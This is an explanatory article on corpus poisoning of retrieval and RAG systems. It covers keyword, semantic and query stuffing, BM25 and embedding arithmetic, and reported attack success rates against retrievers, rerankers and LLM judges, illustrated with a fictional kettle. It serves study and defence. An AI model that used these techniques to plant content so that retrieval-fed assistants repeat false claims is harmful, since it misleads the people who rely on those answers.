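# Keyword stuffing, semantic stuffing and chunk-level redundancy: how documents are made to win top-k retrieval, and how retrievers resist

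## How does a retrieval system choose the passages it returns?

A retrieval system takes a query and selects the most relevant passages from a collection of documents. Web search engines are a familiar example. AI assistants now use retrieval systems too, through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system adds the passages it finds to a language model's prompt and the model uses them to answer. A collection may hold millions of passages, but the system usually returns only five or ten. This number is called k, and the passages returned are the top k.

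Website owners have competed for those places since the early web. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes term spamming, an old method of piling keywords into a page's title, text, web address and hidden tags so that it looks relevant to queries it does not answer. Owners want a high rank because clicks fall steeply further down a list of results. With an AI assistant, a passage outside the top k is not used at all, because it never reaches the prompt.

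### One query, step by step

Suppose someone asks a shopping assistant "which electric kettle is quietest?" and the assistant draws on a collection of reviews, manuals and forum threads.

A retrieval system does much of its work before a question arrives. It cuts every document into chunks, which it indexes and retrieves separately. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested chunks of 128, 256 and 512 characters, the smallest of which holds a sentence or two. A long review therefore competes as dozens of separate chunks, and a statement split between two chunks may lose its meaning. The system then builds an index. For lexical search, the index lists which chunks contain each word and how often. For search by meaning, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, typically several hundred numbers, which the system stores.

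When the question comes in, the retriever scores the chunks against it. Lexical retrievers mostly use BM25, a formula that rewards a chunk for containing the query's words, rare ones above all, and makes allowance for its length. A dense retriever turns the question into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

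cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A query at (3, 4) and a chunk at (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each. Dividing the dot product by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the chunk's vector to (8, 6) doesn't change the similarity, but it would double the chunk's score in some retrievers, which rank by the dot product alone. Training places texts of similar meaning near each other, so a chunk about "a jug that boils without a roar" can score well for the kettle question without sharing a word with it.

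Many systems run both keyword and semantic search and merge the results. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method called reciprocal-rank fusion, which gives a passage 1/(60 + its rank) for each list it appears in and orders passages by their totals. A passage that is first in one list and missing from the other scores 1/61, about 0.016. A passage that is tenth in both scores 2/70, about 0.029, and so ranks higher. Fusion therefore favours text that matches the query fairly well in both wording and meaning.

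The retriever then keeps the k highest-scoring chunks. A simple system sends them straight to the language model. Other systems first use a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and one passage together, to reorder the chunks, and keep only the best m. Running a reranker over millions of chunks would take too long, so the faster score is used first to narrow the list. In *Illusions of Relevance*, for instance, Tamber and Lin (2025) gave their rerankers the top 100 passages from a BM25 search. They also studied LLM relevance judges, which are language models prompted to grade a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3. A reranking system may still drop a chunk with a good vector score. Nie and colleagues found that rerankers favour passages that make sense on their own and contain an answer.

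Finally, the language model receives an instruction, the question and the selected chunks, and writes its reply. According to *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), the collection determines what information is available, the retriever determines which of it reaches the model, and the model determines how it is used.

### The k-th best honest passage

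Suppose the five best honest chunks for the kettle question score 0.82, 0.79, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.66, and k is 3. Someone plants a chunk that scores 0.75. Two honest chunks still beat it, yet it takes third place, and the chunk at 0.74 drops out. In general a single planted passage p enters the top k for a query q when

s(q, p) > s_k(q),

where s is the retriever's score and s_k(q) is the k-th highest score among the honest passages. The planted passage never has to be the best.

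This condition does not depend on the size of the collection, so a million more chunks about gardening would leave the bar at 0.74. This helps explain how attacks can succeed with a tiny share of the corpus. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) added five texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 texts and usually filled most of the five places the language model would read. The bar depends on how well honest authors have covered the question being asked, so it is high for a much-reviewed kettle and very low for a question nobody has answered.

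Getting several planted passages into the top k is harder. For j of them to get in, the weakest must beat the honest passage ranked k − j + 1. In the example, two planted passages must each score above 0.79, and three must each score above 0.82. A larger k makes it easier to get a single passage in. At k = 5 the score it must beat falls to 0.66, although the model then reads four honest passages as well.

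### Three techniques and a fictional kettle

In this example, the kettle is called the Ostrel. The payload, meaning the content the attacker wants read, is the claim that the Ostrel is the quietest kettle on sale. The attacker plants the rest of the text to get that claim retrieved.

Keyword stuffing adds or repeats query words regardless of what the text is about, as in "Quiet kettle, quietest electric kettle, electric kettle quiet: Ostrel." It most directly targets lexical scores.

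Semantic stuffing is writing a passage whose meaning matches many phrasings of a question, so that its vector lies close to the vectors of all those phrasings. For example, a passage about a kettle might read, "If the morning boil wakes the baby, or you share a thin wall with a light sleeper, the Ostrel heats water with barely a murmur." A retriever could return it for both "kettle that won't wake anyone" and "low-noise kettle for a flat".

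Chunk-level redundancy is the repetition of content throughout a document so that each chunk can be retrieved on its own, wherever the document is split. An Ostrel page written this way would repeat the kettle's name and the claim that it is quiet in the paragraphs on price, warranty and descaling. A reader of the whole page finds this tedious, but a retriever that returns only one of those paragraphs still returns the claim.

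A manufacturer whose kettle is quiet could write all three texts without lying. Careful technical writers already repeat the product's name in each section for readers who start partway through the document.

"Semantic stuffing" and "chunk-level redundancy" are descriptive names, and the research literature uses other terms. Tamber and Lin use "query injection" for inserting the full query into a passage, and "keyword injection" for inserting its terms without filler words such as "the". In what they call "sentence injection", the attacker instead inserts the payload into a passage that already ranks well. Liu and colleagues divide the field by target, with adversarial retrieval attacks aimed at the first search and adversarial ranking attacks aimed at the reranker.

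The most common label is corpus poisoning, which means planting documents in the collection that a retriever searches. It differs from poisoning training data because the attacker changes only what the model searches, not the model itself. Usage is loose, though. Zou and colleagues call their own method knowledge corruption and reserve "corpus poisoning attack" for an earlier technique that plants meaningless strings.

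### What the attacker knows and can do

Almost every study assumes that the attacker can add text to the collection but cannot read the rest of it. Such an attacker does not know what score a passage needs to reach the top k for a given question, and can only make the score as high as possible. Papers differ widely in what else they assume the attacker knows, and their results vary with these assumptions.

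Knowing the query matters most for simple methods. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) describe three levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker may know the exact questions, only their subject (such as quiet kettles), or almost nothing, and so aim at questions of every kind. They consider the second case the realistic one, because a promoter knows the topic but does not control how people phrase their searches.

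Sung and colleagues tested how well planted documents rank when they contain only some of a query's significant words. They used 162 long queries from SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, and planted five documents for each. With two words chosen at random, about a fifth of the total, at least one planted document reached the top ten for 39.5% of the queries. With four words, the figure was 89.5%. The two-word rate was far higher on NFCorpus, a medical collection, but queries there average only 2.48 significant words, so two words were often the entire query.

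Research on attacking retrievers assumes different levels of knowledge about the model, and the labels for these levels are inconsistent. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute which changes to a text raise its score. This access is not unusual, since Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that many deployed systems use openly published embedding models, one of which had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025. A black-box attacker has no weights, but definitions differ on whether the attacker can query the retriever. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, a black-box attacker can send queries and observe the ranked results. Liu and colleagues describe attackers who use those results to train an imitation of the model and then attack the imitation. The black-box attacker of Zou and colleagues cannot query the retriever at all. Some papers grant partial access, such as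 the reranker's scores, which Tran and colleagues call gray-box. Comparing two "black-box" success rates therefore requires checking what access each attacker had.

Operators usually keep the chunk size secret. Much of the earlier work avoided this issue by treating each planted text as a single chunk. Nie and colleagues assume instead that the attacker does not know where the text will be split, which is closer to the situation of anyone who publishes a web page.

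The weakest assumption about attackers is that they can add a document. Zou and colleagues mention hosting a website, posting fake news and, for a company's private collection, an insider who uploads a file. Attackers can also edit existing pages, which any wiki allows. *RAGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, lists user-generated content as an entry point, and Ben-Tov and Sharif name Reddit comments and customer-service records. A comment gives its author less control than a whole page does, since a chunk may mix it with other people's text, but it is on a site that the operator has already chosen to index.

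### Two measures of success

Two rates measure the success of a planted passage, and papers do not always report both. The retrieval rate at k is the share of test queries for which a planted passage appears among the top k. Ben-Tov and Sharif call it appeared@k, Sung and colleagues call it target exposure@10, and Tamber and Lin call it R@1 and R@5. The answer attack rate is the share of test queries for which the language model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

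Zou and colleagues showed how much the two can differ. They planted five texts for each of 100 questions, had the retriever return five texts per question, and used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, to answer. They measured retrieval as the average share of the five returned texts that were planted. This is stricter than the retrieval rate at 5, which requires only one planted text among the five. The figures below are for Natural Questions, a set of real search questions.

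| Planted text | Share of the five places filled | Answer attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| A false statement alone | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| The question and the false statement | 0.96 | 0.97 |

A copy of the question fills every place in the results because no text is more similar to the question, but it contains no answer for the model to repeat. The false statement alone filled fewer than half the places and still changed more than two thirds of the answers, because one persuasive passage among five can be enough. Zou and colleagues call the need to be retrieved the retrieval condition, and the need to make the model give the false answer the generation condition. *ToxicRAG* (2026) likewise counts an attack as successful only if the passage is retrieved and the model adopts its claim.

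The relation between the measures is simple arithmetic. If R is the retrieval rate at k, a is the chance that the model gives the chosen answer when a planted passage is in the prompt, and b is the chance that it gives that answer anyway, then

answer attack rate = R × a + (1 − R) × b.

If the retrieval rate is 0.9 and a is 0.05, the answer attack rate is below 0.15 even when b is as high as 0.5. The term b is rarely zero. In the same experiment, one set of planted texts filled almost none of the places, yet the model still gave the chosen wrong answer to 2% of the questions. If that answer were a popular misconception, b would be much higher, and the attacker would get credit for mistakes the model would have made anyway.

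A high answer attack rate can also come from a test that skips retrieval. Ben-Tov and Sharif criticise studies that assume the planted passage has been retrieved and measure only how the model then responds, which gives an estimate of a but not of R.

When Sung and colleagues planted five documents containing the full query, their hybrid retriever returned at least one for every SciFact query, a retrieval rate of 100%. But for 54.7% of those queries, a relevant honest document was still in the top ten. They tested only the retriever, not whether a model given both kinds of document would repeat the false claim.

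Studies also use the same label for different measures. Zou and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the answer attack rate, but in the ranking research that Liu and colleagues survey, it means the share of documents whose rank improved, so a move from 90th to 80th place would count. A "hit" also needs a definition when an experiment attacks many queries at once. In one test on NFCorpus, Sung and colleagues planted separate documents for each query in a shared collection and searched it with latent semantic analysis, an older vector method. The top ten results included a document planted for the query being searched in 80.5% of cases, and a document planted for any of the queries in 96.6%.

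## How far does repeating words raise a lexical score?

Early web search engines judged relevance largely by counting words. A page ranked higher if it contained the query's words more often or more densely, so website owners in the 1990s repeated those words. Some put them at the foot of the page in white letters on a white background so visitors would not notice them. Others filled the keywords meta tag, a line in a page's code that lists its subjects. By May 1996 a Boston newspaper was using the word "spamdexing" for pages that carried hundreds of irrelevant terms.

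Website owners measured keyword density, the percentage of a page's words that are a given keyword. A 400-word page that contains "kettle" 12 times has a density of 3%.

*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) explains why keyword density mattered. Search engines of the time used variants of TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's frequency on the page (TF) by a measure of its rarity in the collection (IDF), then sums the products over the query's words. In the paper's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, for a TF of 0.2, and appears in 4 of the collection's 40 documents, for an IDF of 10. The word therefore adds 2 to the page's score.

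TF in this example is keyword density, so the score rises linearly with it, and a page containing only the word "apple" gets the maximum of 10. If all the words in a query are equally rare, the score depends only on the total share of the page they fill, so "quiet quiet quiet" scores the same as "quiet electric kettle".

### Four kinds of term spam

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define spam as any deliberate action that raises a page's rank without improving its true value. They point out that this includes much of what search engine optimisers called ethical. By changing a page's words, a spammer can try to get a very high score for one query or at least some score for many queries. The paper distinguishes four ways of choosing the words.

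Repetition means using one or a few chosen words many times, as when a page about kettles ends with "quiet kettle" on forty consecutive lines. It raises the page's ranking for a small number of queries.

Dumping adds a large number of unrelated words to a page, sometimes an entire dictionary. The page then scores badly for almost every query, but it can still rank well for an obscure word. If only two other pages contain that word, for example, even a poor score puts it on the first page of results.

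Weaving scatters spam words through copied text. The paper's example is a sentence about saying the right thing in the right place, with "airfare", "plane tickets" and "hotel rooms" inserted at random points. The copied text may rank on its own if its subject is rare enough. It also dilutes the spam words, which helps the page get past filters that look for plain repetition.

Phrase stitching joins sentences or parts of sentences from different sources so that the page may appear in searches for any of their subjects. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina demonstrate it by stitching together pieces of their own paper. The result reads almost like an abstract at first, but then becomes ungrammatical.

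Search engines responded partly by detecting such pages, and Bigdeli et al. note that simple filters often caught inflated word counts. Search engines also gave less weight to the parts of a page that spammers used most. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina found that meta tags were already getting little or no weight, and Google said in 2009 that it ignored the keywords tag. Large companies were penalized too. In 2006 Google removed BMW's German site from its search results for using doorway pages, which are pages full of keywords that exist only to rank and send visitors to another page. Google's spam policy still prohibits keyword stuffing. Filters and penalties don't change how the scoring formula treats repeated words, but a better formula can reduce how much repetition raises the score.

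### BM25, term by term

BM25 dates from the 1990s but remains competitive with much newer methods. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) tested retrievers on about 150 questions of the kind that employees ask about company documents. With ten passages returned, BM25 had a combined score of 83.0%, compared with 70.0% for a dense retriever. The test favoured exact matching because such questions contain exact names and terms, and the misleading documents resembled the right ones in meaning.

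For each word in the query, BM25 gives a document

idf × tf(k1 + 1) / (tf + k1(1 − b + b·dl/avgdl))

and the document's score is the sum over all the query's words. In a RAG system the "document" is usually a chunk. The parts are as follows:

- tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document.
- idf measures the word's rarity. A common version is log((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word.
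- dl is the document's length in words, and avgdl is the average length in the collection.
- k1 sets how quickly further occurrences stop counting. A typical value is 1.2.
- b sets how much length matters, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). A typical value is 0.75.

For a document of average length, dl/avgdl is 1 and the expression after k1 is also 1. With k1 at 1.2, the part of the formula that depends on repetition becomes 2.2 × tf / (tf + 1.2). One occurrence gives 1, two give 1.375, ten give 1.964 and fifty give 2.148. The second occurrence adds 0.375, while the last forty of the fifty together add 0.184. This levelling-off is called saturation, and it keeps the value below 2.2 however often the word is repeated. Fifty occurrences are therefore worth a little over twice as much as one, whereas under a raw count they would be worth fifty times as much.

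The curve comes from the 2-Poisson model, which Robertson and Walker (1994) used to develop term weights. In that model, a word appears occasionally in documents on other subjects and more often in documents about the thing it names, so its count is evidence of what a document is about. A page that uses "kettle" ten times is almost certainly about kettles, and an eleventh use adds almost no evidence, so the weight has a ceiling. The model assumes that authors choose words to suit their subject. Someone who writes with the formula in mind breaks that assumption, and BM25 cannot detect this because it ignores word order and gives a scrambled list the same score as a sentence made of the same words.

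### Covering the query and repeating it

Suppose the query is "quiet electric kettle" and each word has an idf of 1. An honest review of average length contains "quiet" and "kettle" twice each but omits "electric", which its readers take for granted. It scores 1.375 + 1.375, or 2.75. A stuffed page of the same length contains all three words five times each and scores 3 × 1.774, or 5.32.

Most of the stuffed page's lead comes from containing all three words. If it used each word just once, it would score 3.00, which already beats the review's 2.75. A page that only repeated "kettle" would stay below 2.2 no matter how many times it did so, and would lose to the review. Adding "electric" once would raise the review's score to 3.75. Reaching that score by repeating "quiet" and "kettle" would take seven uses of each, or ten extra words instead of one.

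Saturation therefore limits how much repeating each word can add to the score, but not how many different query words a page can include. The score can approach 6.6 for a three-word query and 22 for a ten-word query. Setting k1 to 0 would remove any gain from repetition, because each query word on the page would count exactly 1, but the stuffed page would still win by 3 to 2. It would win less often against honest pages that cover the query. With k1 at 1.2, a review that used all three words twice each would score 4.125, and a stuffed page of the same length could score at most about 1.6 times as much.

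### What length normalisation does

Even without keyword stuffing, one page may be longer than another because its author has more to say or is wordier. The formula should discount extra occurrences of a word that come from wordiness, but it should not penalize a page for covering more material. With b set to 0.75, BM25 compromises by discounting long pages heavily but not fully, and it gives short pages a bonus.

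The table shows the repetition factor for one word in a collection whose documents average 200 words.

| Occurrences | 20-word page | 200-word page | 2,000-word page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.583 | 1.000 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 1.841 | 1.375 | 0.389 |
| 5 | 2.041 | 1.774 | 0.769 |
| 10 | 2.117 | 1.964 | 1.140 |

A 20-word page that uses each of the three query words once scores 4.75, more than a 200-word page that uses each three times. Using each word five times leaves room for only five other words and raises the short page's score to 6.12, close to the ceiling. A 2,000-word page with the same fifteen query words scores 2.31, less than the honest review. The long page would have to use each word 39 times to get back to 5.32.

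The ceiling of 2.2 per word is the same at every length, but a short stuffed page nearly reaches it after a few repetitions, while a long page needs more. BM25 therefore favours an attacker who can plant short texts over one who weaves spam words into a long copied article, because the second must repeat the words more often to get the same score.

Repetition also makes a page longer, which can lower its score. Suppose a 200-word page uses each of the three query words twice and scores 4.125. Adding "quiet" another 200 times doubles the page's length. The factor for "quiet" rises to 2.18, but the factors for "electric" and "kettle" each fall from 1.375 to 1.07, and the total is 4.32. After 300 additions, the score is 4.12, slightly below the original. Adding each query word three more times instead would have raised the original score to 5.29.

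### How planted copies of a query fare

Sung and colleagues also ran their full-query attack against BM25 alone, using text that includes the query's words without deliberately repeating them. Each of the five planted documents was the query followed by a passage. The collections held 5,183 documents (SciFact) and 3,633 documents (NFCorpus). They measured the damage with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is highest when the relevant documents rank first in the top ten results.

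On SciFact, all five planted documents reached BM25's top ten for every query, and nDCG@10 fell from 0.662 to 0.255. Relevant documents mostly moved down but stayed in the top ten, which included at least one of them for 80% of queries before the attack and 74% afterwards. A system that passes ten passages to a language model would therefore usually include a relevant document along with the five planted ones, while a system that passes three might include none. On NFCorpus, at least one planted document reached the top ten for 87.6% of queries, and nDCG@10 fell from 0.308 to 0.181.

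Appending the passage hardly affected BM25. Compared with planting the query alone, it left nDCG@10 unchanged on SciFact and raised it by 0.004 on NFCorpus, so the attack there was marginally weaker, as length normalisation would predict. An attacker can therefore add a payload after the copied query with almost no loss of rank.

The formula may explain why NFCorpus was harder. Its queries are very short, whereas SciFact's contain 8.33 significant words on average. Suppose again that all words are equally rare and that a planted document is a tenth of the average length and contains each query word once. For an eight-word query, it scores 12.7, while an honest document of average length that uses five of the eight words three times each scores 7.9. For a two-word query, the planted document scores 3.17, while an honest document that uses both words five times each scores 3.55. The planted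 document now loses because honest documents on the subject also contain the whole query and naturally repeat its words. Using each word twice would raise the planted document's score to 3.68 and put it ahead. Repetition therefore matters most for short queries, where competing documents tend to contain all the words. For long queries, the number of query words a document contains usually decides which document ranks higher.

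Sung and colleagues kept idf and average length fixed at their values in the clean collection, so that any change in ranking came only from the added documents. In a live index, the planted documents would also count toward those statistics, though five would barely change them. When the study attacked every query at once, planted texts made up 22% of the SciFact collection. Adding that many short texts would lower the average length and make the original documents long by comparison.

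### Rare words

Some query words are rarer than others, and because of idf, a single use of a rare word can add more to the score than any number of repetitions of a common one. If 50,000 chunks in a collection of a million contain "quiet" and 1,000 contain "kettle", their idfs are 2.94 and 6.91, using natural logarithms. In a chunk of average length, repeating "quiet" can never contribute more than 2.2 × 2.94, or 6.48, while a single "kettle" contributes 6.91. An author with room for one more word therefore gains the most by adding the rarest query word that the page still lacks.

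Names are even rarer. If four chunks in the collection mention the Ostrel, the fictional kettle from the previous section, the name's idf is 12.3. A query that includes the name gives a large score to any chunk that contains it, and hardly any honest chunks do. Having few competitors makes the top k easier to reach, which is also why dumping works, but here the chunk doesn't need to include the dictionary.

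An outside attacker can't compute these values exactly, because idf depends on the whole collection. Sung and colleagues therefore treat an attacker who picks out a query's rarest words as unusually well informed. *Confundo* (2026), which presents a method for generating poisoned texts, avoids the need for idf by measuring lexical similarity with only the term-frequency component of BM25. It also measures closeness in several embedding models. But the lack of exact values hinders an attacker only slightly, since anyone can guess that "kettle" is rarer than "quiet".

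Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina assume that spammers have no real control over idf either, and this is mostly true. For example, five planted chunks that mention the Ostrel would lower the name's idf from 12.3 to 11.6, for both planted and honest text.

### Titles, links and addresses

Search engines give different weights to a web page's text fields, which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list as the body, the title, the meta tags, the page's address and the anchor text (the wording of links that point to the page). Titles and anchor text usually counted for more than the body because they tend to summarise a page, so spammers targeted them. Search engines also indexed anchor text for both the page containing the link and the page it pointed to, so one stuffed link could raise the scores of both. Some spammers packed camera models into web addresses, and a few set up their own name servers to answer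 for any address within a domain, which let them create as many stuffed addresses as they wanted.

Scoring fields separately can weaken the limit that saturation puts on repetition. Suppose a system runs BM25 on the title, the anchor text and the body, then adds the three scores with equal weight. A word that occurs once in each field, all of average length, scores 3 × idf, and its maximum score rises from 2.2 × idf to 6.6 × idf because each field saturates separately. The variant BM25F adds up a word's occurrences across the fields first and applies saturation once, so the same three occurrences score 1.571 × idf and the maximum stays at 2.2 × idf.

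BM25F can still give words in the title more weight than words in the body. With a title weight of 5, one occurrence in the title counts as five in the body and adds 1.774 × idf to the score of a document of average weighted length. A stuffer can therefore get most of the available gain by putting a keyword in the title once, which no reader would call stuffing. Honest authors also name their subject in the title, so a system that removed the extra weight would lose a useful clue to relevance.

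### Learned sparse retrievers

BM25 can't match a query about a car to a page that says only "automobile". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this example to introduce learned sparse retrieval, which still uses an index of weighted words, but a language model sets the weights. The model also gives weight to related words that the page doesn't contain. SPLADE is the best-known family of such retrievers.

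Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff (2026), in *Understanding Wacky Weights*, set out how SPLADE arrives at its weights. At every position in a text, the model produces a raw score for each word in its vocabulary, and SPLADE turns the raw score into a weight:

weight = log(1 + max(0, raw score)).

Most versions then take, for each vocabulary word, the highest weight at any position. Suppose every "kettle" on a page produces a raw score of 5 for the word "kettle" and no other position produces a higher one. The page's weight for "kettle" is then log 6, or 1.79, whether the word appears once or ten times. The first version of SPLADE added the weights up instead, as *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025) describes, so ten occurrences would have given the page 17.9. The logarithm doesn't prevent this because it limits the weight of each occurrence, not the number of occurrences.

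Taking the highest weight limits repetition more strictly than BM25 does, since a second occurrence adds nothing by itself. Repetition may still help indirectly, because the model scores each word in context and can give "kettle" a higher raw score in one sentence than in another. An author who uses the word in ten sentences therefore has ten chances of a high maximum. Covering more of the query's words still raises the score, because the final score adds up their contributions. SPLADE's formula also has no counterpart to dl/avgdl, so a long page that touches on many subjects avoids BM25's direct length penalty.

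SPLADE can also give weight to words with no obvious connection to the text. Polyakov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one version expanded the query "androgen receptor define" with "is", "the", "for" and a comma, all with high weights. A page could in principle gain from words that no human would recognise as keywords. Polyakov and colleagues investigated where these weights come from and how much retrieval quality depends on them. They did not test stuffed pages, so SPLADE's resistance to repetition and its weakness against pages that cover many words are inferred from its arithmetic, not measured.

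## Does repeating the query also fool embedding models, rerankers and LLM judges?

Repeating the query can also fool embedding models and rerankers, even though they take context into account and BM25 doesn't. With embedding models, one copy of the query in unrelated text usually has little effect, but two or three can move the text to the top of the results. Rerankers respond similarly. Newer LLM judges, which also consider context, mostly reject such text, but they give high grades to good passages that contain an unrelated sentence.

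Tamber and Lin tested all three kinds of model on the same queries, taken from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks (DL19 and DL20) of TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. The collection was MS MARCO, which holds 8.8 million passages averaging 58 words.

For each query, they drew five random passages from the collection and made five strings of scrambled words, matched in length to the passages. They then inserted the whole query, or only its keywords, one to three times at the start, middle or end of each text. Each test planted a single passage. The random passages stand in for an attacker's payload, since an attacker who can get any text ranked at the top can do the same with an advertisement.

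### Copies of the query in unrelated text

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the planted passage ranked first when Tamber and Lin put the whole query at its start. The first five models are embedding models and the last four are rerankers.

| Model | Random passage, 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | Scrambled words, 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 0.4 | 9.3 | 17.5 | 2.3 | 28.2 | 43.5 |
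| BGE-large | 0.0 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 3.5 | 29.1 | 38.6 |
| E5, fine-tuned | 0.0 | 9.9 | 20.4 | 0.4 | 19.2 | 22.7 |
| E5, unsupervised | 6.8 | 9.1 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 42.3 | 47.8 |
| Arctic-base | 0.6 | 10.9 | 16.3 | 1.0 | 21.4 | 30.5 |
| MiniLM | 13.0 | 21.9 | 24.7 | 8.9 | 17.5 | 20.2 |
| MonoT5-base | 7.6 | 23.1 | 29.3 | 10.5 | 29.5 | 32.8 |
| MonoT5-large | 4.5 | 20.6 | 27.2 | 16.7 | 34.6 | 39.0 |
| RankT5-base | 1.9 | 10.9 | 15.7 | 4.5 | 19.2 | 23.3 |

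Most of the gain with embedding models comes from the second and third copies of the query, whereas with BM25 most of it comes from including each query word once. With four of the five embedding models, a random passage containing one copy of the query almost never ranked first, while a passage containing three copies ranked first in 12% to 20% of cases.

A passage doesn't have to rank first to reach a language model that receives the top five. Three copies of the query put a random passage in the top five in 42.9% of cases with BGE-base and 61.2% with MonoT5-base. For scrambled words, the figures were 74.6% and 65.6%.

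Keywords alone worked less well than the whole query. A random passage with the keywords inserted three times ranked first in 6.6% of cases with BGE-base and 19.8% with MonoT5-base. An attacker who knows the main terms but not the exact wording therefore loses some of the effect, but far from all of it.

The rates for embedding models and rerankers are not directly comparable, because Tamber and Lin ranked each planted passage against the entire collection for the embedding models but against only 100 BM25 candidates for the rerankers. If BM25 missed some of the best genuine passages, the planted passage had weaker competition in the reranker test. That test also assumes that the planted passage has already reached the candidate list.

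Multiplying the attack's success rates against two models underestimates the risk to a system that uses both if the same passages tend to fool both. With three copies of the query in a random passage, the attack succeeded 12.0% of the time against BGE-large and 27.2% of the time against MonoT5-large, which multiply to about 3%. Tamber and Lin found that many of the same query-stuffed passages fooled both models, so the true rate is probably higher.

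Larger models were not consistently more resistant to query repetition. BGE-large ranked stuffed random passages first less often than BGE-base did, but it ranked scrambled words first slightly more often when they contained one or two copies of the query. MonoT5-large did better than MonoT5-base on random passages and worse on scrambled words.

Position also mattered. Moving a single copy of the query from the start of a random passage to the end cut the share of cases in which MonoT5-base ranked the passage first from 7.6% to zero. The clearest exception to this pattern was unsupervised E5, which ranked the passage first in 22.1% of cases with the copy at the end, compared with 6.8% at the start.

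### Why copies change an embedding

An embedding model computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word), then combines these into one vector for the passage, a step called pooling. Mean pooling averages the token vectors. The main alternative keeps only the vector of a special marker placed before the text, which includes information from all the tokens. Either way, a few hundred numbers have to represent the whole passage, so unrelated content dilutes the part that matches the query.

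A simplified calculation shows how copies of the query counteract this dilution under mean pooling. Suppose each word of a six-word query contributes a vector of length 1 in the query's direction, and the passage contains 60 other words whose vectors are perpendicular to that direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, so adding the vectors gives the same result as averaging them.

In a coherent passage about elephants, the 60 vectors might all point roughly the same way and add up to a length of 60. One copy of the query then gives a similarity of 6/√(6² + 60²), or 0.10. Two copies give 0.20 and three give 0.29. In scrambled text, the 60 vectors point in many directions and partly cancel. If they add up to a length of only 24, one copy gives 0.24, two give 0.45 and three give 0.60.

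The calculation reproduces two of Tamber and Lin's findings, that repeating the query helps and that scrambled words carry it better than a real passage does. They suggest a similar reason for the second finding, that scrambled text has no coherent context to compete with the query, but they say the cause is not entirely clear. The calculation leaves out how a real model adjusts each token's vector to the words around it. An average also cannot explain why the start of a passage matters more than the end.

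### Preferences for short, early, repeated and literal text

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) measured such effects one at a time in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*. They used Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia texts in which annotators have marked facts as a subject, a relation and an object. Each fact supplies a question, such as "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", and the sentence that answers it. For each comparison, they built 250 pairs of documents that differed in one respect and checked which document in each pair scored higher.

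The results are paired t-statistics. A t-statistic is the average difference in score divided by its standard error, and with 250 pairs a value above 1.97 is significant at the 5% level. It shows how consistent a difference is across questions, not how large it is.

Four preferences appeared in the models they tested:

- **Short text.** The answering sentence scored higher alone than when the rest of the document followed it.
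- **Early mention.** The same sentence scored higher at the start of a document than further down.
- **Repetition.** A document scored higher if its other sentences named the subject of the question again.
- **Literal match.** A document scored higher if it used the same form of a name as the question, such as "US" and not "United States". When the question used the short form, the t-statistic for matching it was 14.37 for a fine-tuned version of Contriever and 16.62 for Dragon+.

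Dividing a t-statistic by the square root of 250 gives the average difference in standard deviations. This is about 0.9 for Contriever's preference for literal matches, so the preference is strong as well as reliable.

Repetition was the weakest of the four. Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 ordinary retrieval errors by hand and found that repetition was a factor in only 10% of them, whereas long documents were a factor in 55%. The repetition test is also harder to interpret than the others because some of the preference for repetition is reasonable. A document that mentions James Paul Maher three times is more about him than one that mentions him once and then discusses the hat trade.

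The models responded to whether a document contained an answer, but often less strongly than to these surface features. Contriever without fine-tuning scored documents higher when the sentence containing the answer was replaced with one that only named the subject. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to its training, which used pieces of the same document as matching pairs and no labelled questions and answers.

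They then combined the preferences in pairs of documents. One document named the subject twice and added a sentence about it that did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer in the middle of eight sentences from an unrelated document. The best of the eight models, ReasonIR-8B, scored the answering document higher in 8.0% of pairs, and the fine-tuned Contriever did so in 0.8%. ColBERT did so in only 7.6%, even though it stores a vector for every token, so pooling a passage into one vector can't be the whole explanation.

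This test is deliberately extreme, because few honest documents put an answer among sentences about another subject. It also changes length, position, repetition and surrounding content together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But its design resembles an attack. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the short document, five of the six models scored it above the document with the true answer in every pair, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of pairs.

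They also gave documents directly to GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. With the true document, the two models answered 93.6% and 88.0% of questions correctly. Giving them the false document reduced performance by 34% compared with giving them no document. A retriever with these preferences can therefore make a language model perform worse than it would from memory.

Most of Tamber and Lin's results fit the same preferences. A query pasted at the start of a passage is an early, literal match, and further copies add repetition. The preference for literal matches may also explain why the whole query did better than its keywords. But unsupervised E5 did better with a random passage when the query came last, so not every embedding model always favours early text.

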